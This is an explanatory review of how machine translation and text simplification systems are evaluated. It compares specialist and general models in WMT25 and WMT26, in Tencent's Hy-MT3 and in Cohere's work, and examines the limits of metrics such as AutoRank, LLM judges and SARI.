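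Cohere's Command A is a general model, and CommandA-WMT is the same model with preference training for translation and MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs, and AutoRank put CommandA-WMT ahead in all eight. The raters clearly preferred CommandA-WMT for English to Czech (82.6 against 76.4), English to Ukrainian and Czech to Ukrainian, but clearly preferred Command A for Czech to German (86.8 against 85.6) and English to Egyptian Arabic (74.0 against 34.6). In the other three pairs, the ratings did not separate the two systems. Specialising the model therefore helped in some language pairs, but less consistently than the metrics indicated.

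The metrics also agreed poorly with the raters in general. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, rescored the 2025 translations for seven language pairs and 37 systems with reference-free versions of the three trained metrics. They compared the resulting rankings with the raters' using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. MetricX reached 0.29, CometKiwi 0.17 and XCOMET 0.12. A τ of 0.12 means the metric orders about 56% of pairs as the raters do, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training on rewards close to the metrics plausibly explains why Shy in particular came first, but AutoRank would have been unreliable even without such training.

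### English to Egyptian Arabic

This pair shows the largest disagreement. The scores on the individual metrics come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which the organisers released before the human ratings were ready. The report warned that some entrants had optimised their models for the metrics in AutoRank. The last two columns are from the final results.

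| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
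| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Under the formula, Shy came out ahead of Gemini because its leads on three metrics outweighed Gemini's leads with the two judges. On CometKiwi, the best of the 37 systems in the preliminary report scored 0.658 and the 25th percentile was 0.526, so Shy's lead in scaled units is (0.658 − 0.552) / 0.132 = 0.80. Its lead is 0.72 on XCOMET and 0.45 on MetricX. Gemini leads by 0.15 with Command A as the judge and by 0.33 with GPT-4.1, so it would have been ahead of Shy with the two judges alone. Averaged over all five scores, Shy is 0.30 ahead. The distance from the best system to the worst is 2.30, which puts Gemini at about 1 + 36 × 0.30 / 2.30 = 5.7 (the preliminary report gives 5.6).

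The human scores were probably low because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics like CometKiwi would probably miss this, because their input doesn't specify the target language. The prompt for the LLM judges does specify it, and the five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest were also the raters' top five machine systems, though in a different order. Command A, judging with the language specified, still gave its highest score to Algharb.

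Kanojia and colleagues encountered the same weakness in 2026 when they used CometKiwi and MetricX to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. For Kazakh, 51 of the 198 chosen translations were in Russian.

Egyptian Arabic is therefore a poor measure of how well Shy translates in general. A system that writes good Arabic in the wrong variety fails almost every segment, and the online service ONLINE-B, which has no known link to these reward metrics, scored only 1.7.

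### English to Chinese

In English-to-Chinese translation, human raters also scored specialists highest. Algharb, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, came first with 88.4, followed by Shy with 88.2. Claude 4 was the best general model, 1.5 points behind Algharb, and Gemini scored 83.8. The human reference scored 82.1, below ten machine systems.

AutoRank missed Algharb's advantage, giving it 4.2 and Gemini 4.0. The metrics can thus underrate a specialist as well as overrate one.

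Algharb also used more compute per text than the general models, because it chose among candidate translations using MBR and a quality metric. It did not succeed in every language pair. In English to Ukrainian it tied with Gemini (90.0 against 90.3), but in English to Czech it was 12 points behind.

Agreement among the 39 Chinese raters was low. On texts they all rated, the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.23. Averaging hundreds of ratings per system removes much of the random noise, but not a preference that many raters share, such as one for a certain style.

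### What else differed between the systems

Gemini ran in thinking mode, and the organisers set no limit on how long it could think. It produced 16.4 million output tokens and cost about $251 to test, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues could not tell how much the thinking contributed. It can't fully explain the general models' success, since GPT-4.1 outscored Shy in 9 of 15 pairs without it. The general models also did not all compete on equal terms, because the organisers switched thinking off for Qwen3-235B.

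Some specialists competed at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on particular translation instructions, but the competition gave them the same generic prompt as the other models. The organisers marked these models, Tower and EuroLLM, with an [M]. Nobody measured how much this lowered their scores. TowerPlus 9B, the smaller of two Tower models, placed sixth in Icelandic with 57.4, about 20 points behind Gemini.

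The systems also varied widely in size. Shy has 7 billion weights, Command A 111 billion and DeepSeek V3 671 billion. Google does not publish a figure for Gemini. A test of the effect of specialisation alone would need a general model and a specialist of the same size, as with Cohere's pair.

The human scores are more reliable for some languages than for others. The correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.85 for Bhojpuri, so Shy's two failures are well established. It was only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.17 for Maasai. For Czech to German and English to Czech, a single annotator did the scoring, so agreement can't be measured.

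Raters can also be inconsistent about what counts as an error. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Some systems wrote in Latin letters, and raters gave those segments scores from 10 to 90. A translation researcher therefore rated nine of the Serbian translations again, on 40 documents. Gemini, Shy, GPT-4.1 and the human reference were almost always rated highest. The human reference had placed only sixth in the official results, which may have underrated both it and one of the systems that used Latin letters.

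### The same split in 2024

The 2023 WMT findings paper had the subtitle *LLMs Are Here But Not Quite There Yet*. A year later, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reported that Tower-70B led the automatic ranking, while human raters most often put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, at the top. Tower-70B is a 70-billion-parameter specialist from the translation company Unbabel, and it used quality metrics to choose among candidate translations.

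The human ratings of that year were fairly coarse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated part of the English-to-Russian data, where the official ESA scores had split eight systems into only two groups, one of them containing seven systems. New ESA ratings separated the systems into six groups, and ratings under the paper's own protocol, RATE, separated them into seven. A tie in a WMT table may therefore come from noisy ratings rather than from equal quality.

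### 2026: people rate every system

For 2026, the organisers stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that raters would score every system, and WMT's competition page excepted only obviously bad outliers. To limit the cost, the organisers planned to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in. They also planned to have raters compare translations directly. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about a version of the protocol in which a rater scores several translations of the same text at once.

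The Egyptian Arabic results from 2025 show the risk in the old procedure. Command A was 15th of 37 in the preliminary automatic ranking, but raters placed it second among the machine systems. The next two systems in that ranking, Aya Expanse 32B and an online service, were not rated by humans, so nobody knows how raters would have placed them.

Kanojia and colleagues entered their own system in 2026 and recalculated scores from the ratings that WMT released. They name six systems as the strongest: Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT. They compare each with their own entry on texts where people rated both. Based on those differences, the first four appear to be within about 0.3 points of one another, and GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT are roughly 2 points lower. The first four are too close to name a winner, particularly as the systems were not all rated on the same texts.

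Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are general models. Paper titles in the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describe TRIVE as a translation agent and Wayfinder as an agentic ensemble that checks its output afterwards. Lumen's title refers to training for translation that follows instructions, so Lumen is the only clear case of specialist training in the group. Wu and colleagues built UvA-MT around GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without fine-tuning. In 2025 the same university team fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and placed no higher than fifth in any language pair.

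The order further down the ranking depends on how one averages the ratings. A software document could contain up to 37 segments, while each spoken document was a single segment, so averaging over segments instead of documents gives software texts more weight and speech less. Kanojia and colleagues' entry ranks 13th of 44 when ratings are averaged over segments and 20th when they are averaged over documents. Machine translations that people had corrected rise from eighth to second with the same change. Translations that people wrote from scratch rank first with both methods, though they exist for only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied.

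### Specialists in 2026

Kanojia and colleagues' entry also gives some evidence about open translation models. For each document, they generated translations with seven models and kept one, mainly by its MetricX score. The kept translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average human score of 81.4, within about 2 points of the six leaders. Those by open models, such as Google's TranslateGemma or Tencent's HY-MT1.5, averaged 65.2, 14 to 17 points behind the leaders. The two groups of documents were about equally hard, since the Gemini 3.1 Pro entry scored 82.8 on the first and 82.5 on the second.

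TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score of the seven models, averaged over all candidates for the rated documents. It scored 4.63 (lower is better), compared with 5.06 for GPT-5.5 and 5.11 for Gemini. But human raters gave the chosen TranslateGemma documents an average of 54.1 and the chosen Gemini documents 80.9.

These numbers probably make the open models look worse than they are. The translations were selected using MetricX, so the sample contains many whose MetricX scores were too high. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 also ran with their own fixed templates, while the general models received the organisers' instructions for each text. WMT said that failing to follow those instructions would count as an error.

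*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tests Cohere's translation model against the company's general model, Command A+, which is built on the same foundation. Both have 218 billion weights, with 25 billion active for any one token. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored their translations of the WMT26 test set without reference translations. The specialist got 83.6 and the general model 76.5, even though only the general model used thinking mode. Two larger general models, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 397B, each got 81.6. The comparison left out the strongest closed models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

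On an older and easier test set, WMT24++, XCOMET put the general model slightly ahead, 81.0 against 80.6. Kocmi and colleagues put more trust in the judge. On 24,000 translated segments that people had rated for Cohere, their judge prompt, run with GPT-5.4, agreed with the human preference between two translations 51.0% of the time, counting ties, and XCOMET 44.9%. But the specialist's training had also used an LLM judge, both to filter the data and as a reward, so its 7-point lead may be partly inflated in the way that Shy's AutoRank position was. (Kocmi, the lead author, also helps to organise the WMT task, as the paper discloses.)

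LLM judges can also rank human translations differently from human raters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge to rank the WMT26 systems before any human scores were available. Machine translations that people had corrected got the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch, which led in the human ratings, were mid-table at 13.3. The judge may have given higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to translations that departed from the structure of the source.

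## A small translation model against the flagship models of late 2026

Tencent, the developer of Shy-hunyuan-MT, released a new family of translation models in November 2026. The company's paper, *Hy-MT3*, reports that the largest model scores higher than every general model tested with thinking mode off. With thinking on, six general models score higher than Tencent's. LLM judges produced nearly all of these scores, and one of the judges was also among the models being compared.

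### The models and the tests

The three Hy-MT3 models have 1.8, 7 and 30 billion weights. The largest, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only some of the parts. It uses about 3 billion weights for each token. Tencent ran all three models without a thinking step.

The main comparison averages four benchmarks, each with equal weight:

- FLORES-200, a public set of translated sentences, in all 1,056 directions between 33 languages
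- FLORES-200 for 64 further languages, to and from Chinese and English
- the WMT26 test set, in 20 language pairs
- translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese, in 10 directions.

Tencent's main metric is TransRubric, its own set of instructions for an LLM judge. The judge receives the source text, the translation and, for these four benchmarks, a reference. It lists each error with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. Tencent averaged the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. It also ran GEMBA, an older judge prompt, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

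| System | TransRubric, thinking off | TransRubric, thinking on | GEMBA, thinking off | GEMBA, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists** | | | | |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 88.50 | | 81.87 | |
| Hy-MT3-7B | 86.12 | | 80.39 | |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | 78.75 | | 79.24 | |
| Microsoft Translator | 71.09 | | 69.91 | |
| **General models** | | | | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.02 | 91.45 | 81.08 | 82.56 |
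| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 86.01 | 92.13 | 81.47 | 82.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.27 | 94.09 | 78.98 | 82.68 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.55 | 79.94 | 73.84 | 76.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 92.08 | | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 91.84 | | 83.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 89.92 | | 82.23 |

### The lead with thinking off

Hy-MT3 leads Qwen3.8-Max by half a point, and the lead comes from the Mandarin benchmark, where Hy-MT3 scores 83.85 and Qwen3.8-Max 81.94. That benchmark covers 10 translation directions but counts as much as the first benchmark, which covers 1,056. Qwen3.8-Max averages slightly higher on the other three benchmarks, at about 90.4 against 90.1. The published table also gives Qwen3.8-Max's overall average as 88.02, but the scores it lists average 88.27, so the true lead could be as small as 0.2.

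It is safer to call this a tie, which is still impressive for a model of this size. Hy-MT3 also roughly ties with Qwen3.8-Max on 5,000 texts from real use (91.30 against 90.94). But it is clearly behind Qwen3.8-Max on HardMTBench, a set of long Chinese and English texts requiring specialist knowledge (88.93 against 92.30). Tencent suggests that larger models have more room to store such knowledge.

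### Equal compute, equal price or best quality

Tencent estimates the computation for each text as

$$C\approx 2\times N\times T$$

where $N$ is the number of active weights and $T$ the number of tokens the model generates, including any thinking. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Hy-MT3-30B-A3B needs less than a trillion operations per text, which is enough for about 165 tokens. If a model of the same active size first wrote 2,000 tokens of thinking, it would need about 13 trillion. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro use over 30 times as much as Hy-MT3 even with thinking off. Thinking typically multiplies a general model's computation by several times, and sometimes by more than ten.

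At roughly equal compute, the specialist clearly outscores the closest general model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also has about 3 billion active weights. On TransRubric, Qwen trails by 17 points with thinking off and by 8.6 with thinking on, when it uses far more compute. On GEMBA, it trails by 8 and 5 points. The formula leaves out the compute used to read the source text and the memory needed for all 30 billion weights, but these omissions apply to both models.

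Equal price is harder to judge because Tencent gives no prices. *Exstill* (2026) describes how providers sell thinking at several levels of effort. OpenAI, for example, bills thinking tokens as output. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens and increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The price and quality of a model with "thinking on" can therefore vary with the effort setting.

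If only quality matters, the general models win. The six general models with thinking that beat Hy-MT3-30B-A3B on TransRubric also beat it on GEMBA, though by less. GPT-6.1 Sol leads it by 3.6 points on TransRubric and 1.1 on GEMBA.

Tencent's headline comparison, a small specialist against flagships with thinking off, fits none of these three cases. The flagships use far more compute but can't use the mode in which they translate best. The comparison is most relevant to someone who can't wait for a model to think before translating. Tencent's tables also leave out another way to use more compute, which is to have the specialist write 30 translations and pick one, so they don't show how good Hy-MT3 could be with a flagship's compute.

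### Cohere's comparison

Cohere paired the systems the other way round. Its specialist, North Small Translate, does not use thinking, but Kocmi and colleagues left thinking on for every rival that supports it. The specialist still led the best general models by 2 points on the WMT26 texts. This is a harder test than Tencent's headline comparison in one respect, but Cohere tested its model only against two commercial translation services and open models with under a trillion weights. Neither company's headline comparison covers a specialist against the strongest closed models with thinking on, but Tencent did run that comparison and its specialist lost.

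Cohere also built a slower mode in which the same model drafts a translation, marks the errors and repairs them. The two extra passes raised the model's WMT26 score only slightly, from 83.6 to 84.4.

The ranking again depends on the metric. XCOMET scored Google Translate 0.2 points above North Small Translate on the older WMT24++ texts, but the LLM judge scored it 15 points below on the WMT26 texts. The texts also changed, so the judge alone may not explain the difference. Human raters found major errors in 15.8% of one strong system's WMT24 segments and in 24.0% of its WMT26 segments. Kocmi and colleagues argue that XCOMET's word preferences influence the ranking more when errors are rare.

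### Whether thinking improves translation

In February 2026, thinking did not seem to help language models translate. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2025 on nine language pairs from WMT24++. Thinking lowered the average XCOMET score of all four, including drops from 80.4 to 80.1 for Claude 4 Opus and from 78.7 to 74.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

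The researchers found that the models' written reasoning rarely involved revision. A model would split the text into segments, translate each in turn and move on. As a crude measure of revision, the researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", and even the model that used them most averaged only 1.56 per text. They then improved a model's translations by training it on reasoning that followed a translator's steps: a draft, a check for accuracy, a check for fluency and a final version. Most texts were too easy to be useful for this training, so of 320,000 worked examples, the team kept only the 28,000 in which the final version was clearly better than the draft.

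Later results mostly favour thinking. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three small LLM judges scored how much of the meaning was preserved. Thinking helped in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model translates in both directions, so thinking can help at both steps. In Tencent's tests, thinking raised the average scores of all ten models that the team tested with and without it, on both TransRubric and GEMBA.

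The models are newer than those Rajaee and colleagues tested, and the metrics are different. Both changes probably matter. Kocmi co-wrote both the February study and Cohere's later paper, in which the researchers put little trust in XCOMET on those same texts.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Thinking raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 9.8 points on TransRubric but only 3.7 on GEMBA. Kimi's scores on the Mandarin benchmark even moved in opposite directions, rising from 76.9 to 90.9 on TransRubric but slipping from 68.5 to 68.1 on GEMBA.

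Jungo and An (2026), in *The Price of Reasoning*, separated the effect of thinking during training from its effect during use. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3.5 models to translate Swiss legal texts, then translated about 18,100 sentences with each version. The results for the 9-billion-weight model were:

| Thinking in training | Thinking in use | COMET | Output tokens | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
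| No | No | 81.66 | 1.05 million | $0.09 |
| No | Yes | 82.32 | 20.67 million | $1.03 |
| Yes | No | 80.80 | 2.00 million | $0.19 |
| Yes | Yes | 82.50 | 6.27 million | $0.28 |

Thinking during both training and inference tripled the running cost for a gain of 0.84 COMET points. The model trained to think but run with thinking off did worst. Many of the flagships think by default, so if they behave the same way, Tencent's thinking-off scores underrate them compared with a model designed never to think. This is a guess based on two small fine-tuned models.

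### A judge that is also a contestant

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking ranks first on TransRubric, two points ahead of Kimi, but it is also one of TransRubric's two judges. On GEMBA it ranks fourth, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads. DeepSeek may be favouring its own translations as a judge, but the two metrics also use different instructions, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to the choice of judge alone. GEMBA's judge also shares a developer with one of the models being compared, since OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-6.1 Sol.

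A judge may also rate its own output highly because the output is good. Measuring bias therefore requires comparing the judge's rating with other judges' ratings of the same output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes this comparison for answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce the bias.

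Another method uses tasks where a program can check the judge's verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted how often judges passed outputs that had failed a requirement. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed output as one from an unrelated model. Most other judges showed a much smaller bias or none. On medical conversations, where no program can check the answer, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100. A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias without removing it.

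Measured self-preference is much smaller for translation. Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two on the same output. Judges gave translations by their own exact model an extra 0.035 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. But their judges only had to compare two English sentences, while TransRubric's judges read the translation itself, where a model's habits of style are easier to see. Style may cause the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when models judged unlabelled choices from a shared list, which carry no writing style.

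If the Qwen judge rated DeepSeek and Kimi equally, the DeepSeek judge would have to favour its own model by about 4 points to produce DeepSeek's 2-point lead in the average in Hy-MT3's table. That is several times the effect in Burkert and colleagues' translation test, but well within the range Pombal and colleagues found for medical conversations. DeepSeek's first place could therefore be real or a product of bias. Separate scores from the two judges would help to settle this, but Tencent's tables give only the average.

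Hy-MT3's ranking is less exposed to this problem. With thinking enabled, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat it on both metrics, and none of their developers made either TransRubric judge. Hy-MT3's training could still have inflated its scores. Shy's developers used a DeepSeek model as a judge during training, and Tencent says little about how it trained Hy-MT3.

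### How well the judges match people

Tencent checked TransRubric against the human ratings from WMT26. Its average correlation with them was 0.832, the highest in the table, while XCOMET reached 0.681. The high correlation is mostly due to the underlying model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 0.830 in WMT's own evaluation without TransRubric. The check did not include DeepSeek or Qwen, which produced the scores in the main comparison.

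Tencent did include those two judges in a smaller test, on 651 translations between Chinese and English that 10 annotators had also scored. For each pair of translations of the same text, Tencent checked whether a judge or annotator preferred the same one as translation experts did. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of pairs, and the annotators agreed with them on 54.7% on average, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores, which should have helped the annotators. Tencent also calls TransRubric more stable than people, because its scores for a translation varied by 3.3 points and the annotators' by 15.6. But the first figure comes from one judge scoring the same translation repeatedly and the second from ten different people, and a judge can be consistent while repeating the same mistake.

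Outside studies suggest that model judges are weak on minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested two of the judges that Tencent used. It measured how much the errors marked by two raters overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For major errors, two people scored 0.45, and the models came close (0.43 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.41 for Qwen3.5-397B). For minor errors, people scored 0.33 and the models only 0.16 and 0.12. The best systems make few major errors, so minor ones may decide how they rank. The models also had trouble noticing when a translation was in the wrong variety of a language, which was the fault behind Shy's poor result in Egyptian Arabic.

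*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with professional linguists on English-to-Russian translations. GPT-5.4 with a GEMBA prompt found about a quarter of the errors that one expert had marked, while another expert found 47%. A one-point GEMBA gap, such as the one between GPT-6.1 Sol and Hy-MT3, is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

### Low-resource languages

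Hy-MT3 supports 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous generation, Hy-MT2. On the 64 new languages, the 30-billion-weight model's score rose from 67.8 to 92.7 for translation to and from English, and from 63.9 to 91.5 for translation to and from Chinese. Specialist models are often poor in languages that their developers left out, and can become much better once the developers add them.

On the 64 languages that Tencent calls "lower-resource", Hy-MT3 and Qwen3.8-Max with thinking off score within 0.3 points of each other on TransRubric, and Qwen3.8-Max leads by 1.7 points on GEMBA. The 64 include Greek, Swedish and Hungarian as well as Waray and Bashkir, so a high average may hide poor results in the rarest languages.

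LLM judges are also less reliable in low-resource languages. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) finds that a model's bias towards its own text is stronger in these languages, where each model uses a narrow set of phrases. When Cohere used an LLM judge as the reward in training, North Small Translate got worse in a few low-resource languages, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's weakness in them.

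### Game translation, scored by people

Tencent had people score Hy-MT3's translations of video game text. Such text contains formatting tags and placeholders, such as a slot for the player's name. If a translation breaks one, the game may stop working. The team behind *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent game, supplied training data and helped design the test.

Hy-MT3-30B-A3B received the highest overall rating, 89.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 88.7, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were within half a point of Gemini, all with thinking on. Tencent gives no margin of error, so a lead of 0.9 points may not mean much. The difference in terminology is clearer, with errors in 0.08% of texts for Hy-MT3 and 0.54% for Gemini. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 2,600 texts, so Hy-MT3 would have made terminology errors in 2 of them and Gemini in 14.

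In this human-scored test, a specialist matched or beat general models that had thinking turned on. However, the specialist's developers had helped design the test and had collected training data for the field it covered. The general models were also a generation older than those in the main comparison. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the general model closest in size to Hy-MT3, scored 83.4 with thinking on.

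## Text simplification: when the metric rewards the references' style

Text simplification is like translation within a single language. A system rewrites a text so that more people can read it, while trying to keep the meaning. Its intended readers include language learners and people with dyslexia or aphasia, but many others could use it too. *Sentence Simplification Capabilities of Transfer-Based Models* (Štajner, Sheang and Saggion) cites a literacy report on 24 highly developed countries, which found that, on average, more than half of adults could understand only basic vocabulary, short sentences and basic sentence structures.

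A writer can simplify a text by choosing easier words, deleting details or splitting long sentences, and guidelines differ on how much of each to do. The references in a test set therefore follow a particular style, and most metrics give higher scores to output that matches it. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of text can raise its score this way without helping readers.

For several years, the best systems were fine-tuned networks with well under a billion weights. Like the T5 specialist in Heineman and colleagues' comparison, they took control tokens instead of instructions. *Controllable Sentence Simplification* (2020) introduced tokens for length, amount of paraphrasing, word difficulty and sentence structure. MUSS added these tokens to Facebook's BART-large and trained it on simplification pairs and automatically collected paraphrases. *Controllable Sentence Simplification with a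 Unified Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer* (Sheang and Saggion, 2021) added them to Google's T5. The resulting model, Control-T5, beat BART with control tokens by 0.69 to 1.41 points on SARI, the field's standard metric.

### How SARI works

SARI compares an output with the source sentence and with several references. It sorts the words into three groups:

- Added words are in the output but not in the source. They count as correct if a reference adds them too.
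- Kept words are in both. They count as correct to the extent that the references also keep them.
- Deleted words are in the source but not in the output. They count as correct to the extent that the references also drop them.

The program computes an F1 score for each group by comparing the system's edits with the references'. SARI is the average of the three:

$$\text{SARI}=100\times\frac{F_{\text{add}}+F_{\text{keep}}+F_{\text{delete}}}{3}$$

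The full metric repeats this for sequences of two, three and four words and averages the results, but single words are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose the source is *The corporation dismissed its chairman*, and the two references are *The company fired its leader* and *The company fired its head*. Both references keep "the" and "its" and delete the other three words. Between them they add "company", "fired", "leader" and "head".

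| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fired its leader. | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| The company hired its leader. | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 86 |
| The business sacked its boss. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67 |
| The corporation dismissed its chairman. | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 19 |

The third output is as simple and accurate as the references, but it gets no credit for its new words because neither reference contains them. The second output means the opposite of the source but scores 19 points more. Two of its three new words are among the four that the references add, so its F1 for additions is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. Including the longer sequences does not change the order of the four outputs. Extra references would help if one of them contained "sacked".

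### Learned metrics and human ratings

LENS replaces word matching with a neural network that uses the source, the output and the references to predict the rating a person would give, from 0 to 100. Its developers collected the training ratings by showing people several systems' outputs at once. *LENS* reports that the metric matches human ratings more closely than other metrics do, but only for English sentences from Wikipedia and the news. The paper warns that readers of medical texts or children's books may prefer other kinds of edit.

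Papers often report BERTScore and FKGL alongside SARI and LENS. BERTScore measures how similar the words of an output are to those of a reference by comparing a neural network's representations of each word in context. FKGL uses only the lengths of a text's sentences and words, not their meaning, to estimate the US school grade needed to read it.

*The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of these metrics with human ratings of simplicity. Earlier evidence for SARI came from just 372 outputs by four systems, three of them very similar, and the raters agreed only slightly (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Compared with new human ratings of overall simplicity, the metrics scored bad simplifications more reliably than good ones. Using every available reference, up to 22 per sentence,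 did not significantly improve the match with human ratings.

Both findings matter for comparisons with general models, whose outputs are mostly good. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) pointed to the same problem. When people rated human-written simplifications, the conclusions about the metrics were very different from those based on system outputs.

### BLESS: 44 models and MUSS

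Kew, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *BLESS*, tested 44 language models with between 60 million and 176 billion weights. Some had instruction tuning and others only pre-training. The tests covered three datasets:

- ASSET has 359 test sentences from Wikipedia, each with 10 references. Its crowdworkers had instructions to reword, delete and split.
- Newsela consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for four reading levels. Kew and colleagues used 256 sentences with a reference at every level.
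- Med-EASi has 300 short medical texts with one reference each. The references are slightly longer than the originals because they explain medical terms.

Each model received an instruction and three worked examples from the dataset being tested. The researchers tried three prompts and based their analysis on the one that repeated the instructions given to ASSET's crowdworkers. They generated outputs with top-p sampling ($p$ = 0.9, temperature 1) and averaged the results of three runs. They ran MUSS with the settings its developers recommend. The table compares the supervised version of MUSS, trained on Wikipedia pairs, with two of OpenAI's models.

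| Dataset | System | SARI | BERTScore | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | MUSS | 44.90 | 77.71 | 69.23 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.69 | 79.39 | 69.17 |
| | Davinci-002 | 42.84 | 85.91 | 67.09 |
| Newsela | MUSS | 41.24 | 74.10 | 67.61 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.29 | 60.19 | 67.97 |
| | Davinci-002 | 40.25 | 73.62 | 68.58 |
| Med-EASi | MUSS | 35.12 | 43.07 | 59.12 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.14 | 40.67 | 63.80 |
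| | Davinci-002 | 36.34 | 43.67 | 57.71 |

The general model scores higher than the specialist on Wikipedia and lower on news when measured by SARI. When measured by LENS, the two tie on Wikipedia and the general model narrowly wins on news. Kew and colleagues write in their abstract that the best general models perform "comparably" with the specialists, but in their conclusion they write that the general models outperform the specialists. The scores can support either statement, depending on the metric and dataset.

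MUSS's lead on Newsela is also smaller than it appears in the table, because Flan-UL2, an open general model from Google, scored 40.27 on SARI. The prompt may account for a gap of one point. It described ASSET's style, but Newsela's editors had followed a different one, which only the three examples demonstrated. Top-p sampling probably didn't help the general models either, since it also did badly in Shi and colleagues' translation tests.

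Kew and colleagues also scored human references against the other references for the same sentence. On ASSET, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the human references on SARI (47.7 against 45.3). On Newsela, the human references scored 60.1, almost 19 points above MUSS, and they concluded that the best models could not match people there. But the Newsela references are versions of the same article for different reading levels, so they probably share a lot of wording. On LENS, the human lead over Davinci-002 was only 2.4 points.

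SARI also gives fairly high scores to poor outputs. On Med-EASi, the smallest T5 model without instruction tuning scored 34.7 on SARI, nearly as much as MUSS, but its LENS score was 12.7, compared with 59.1 for MUSS. Kew and colleagues saw the smaller T5 models repeat themselves, invent content and copy the prompt. SARI gives credit for deleting the source's words even when the output is unrelated to the source, which probably explains the T5 model's score.

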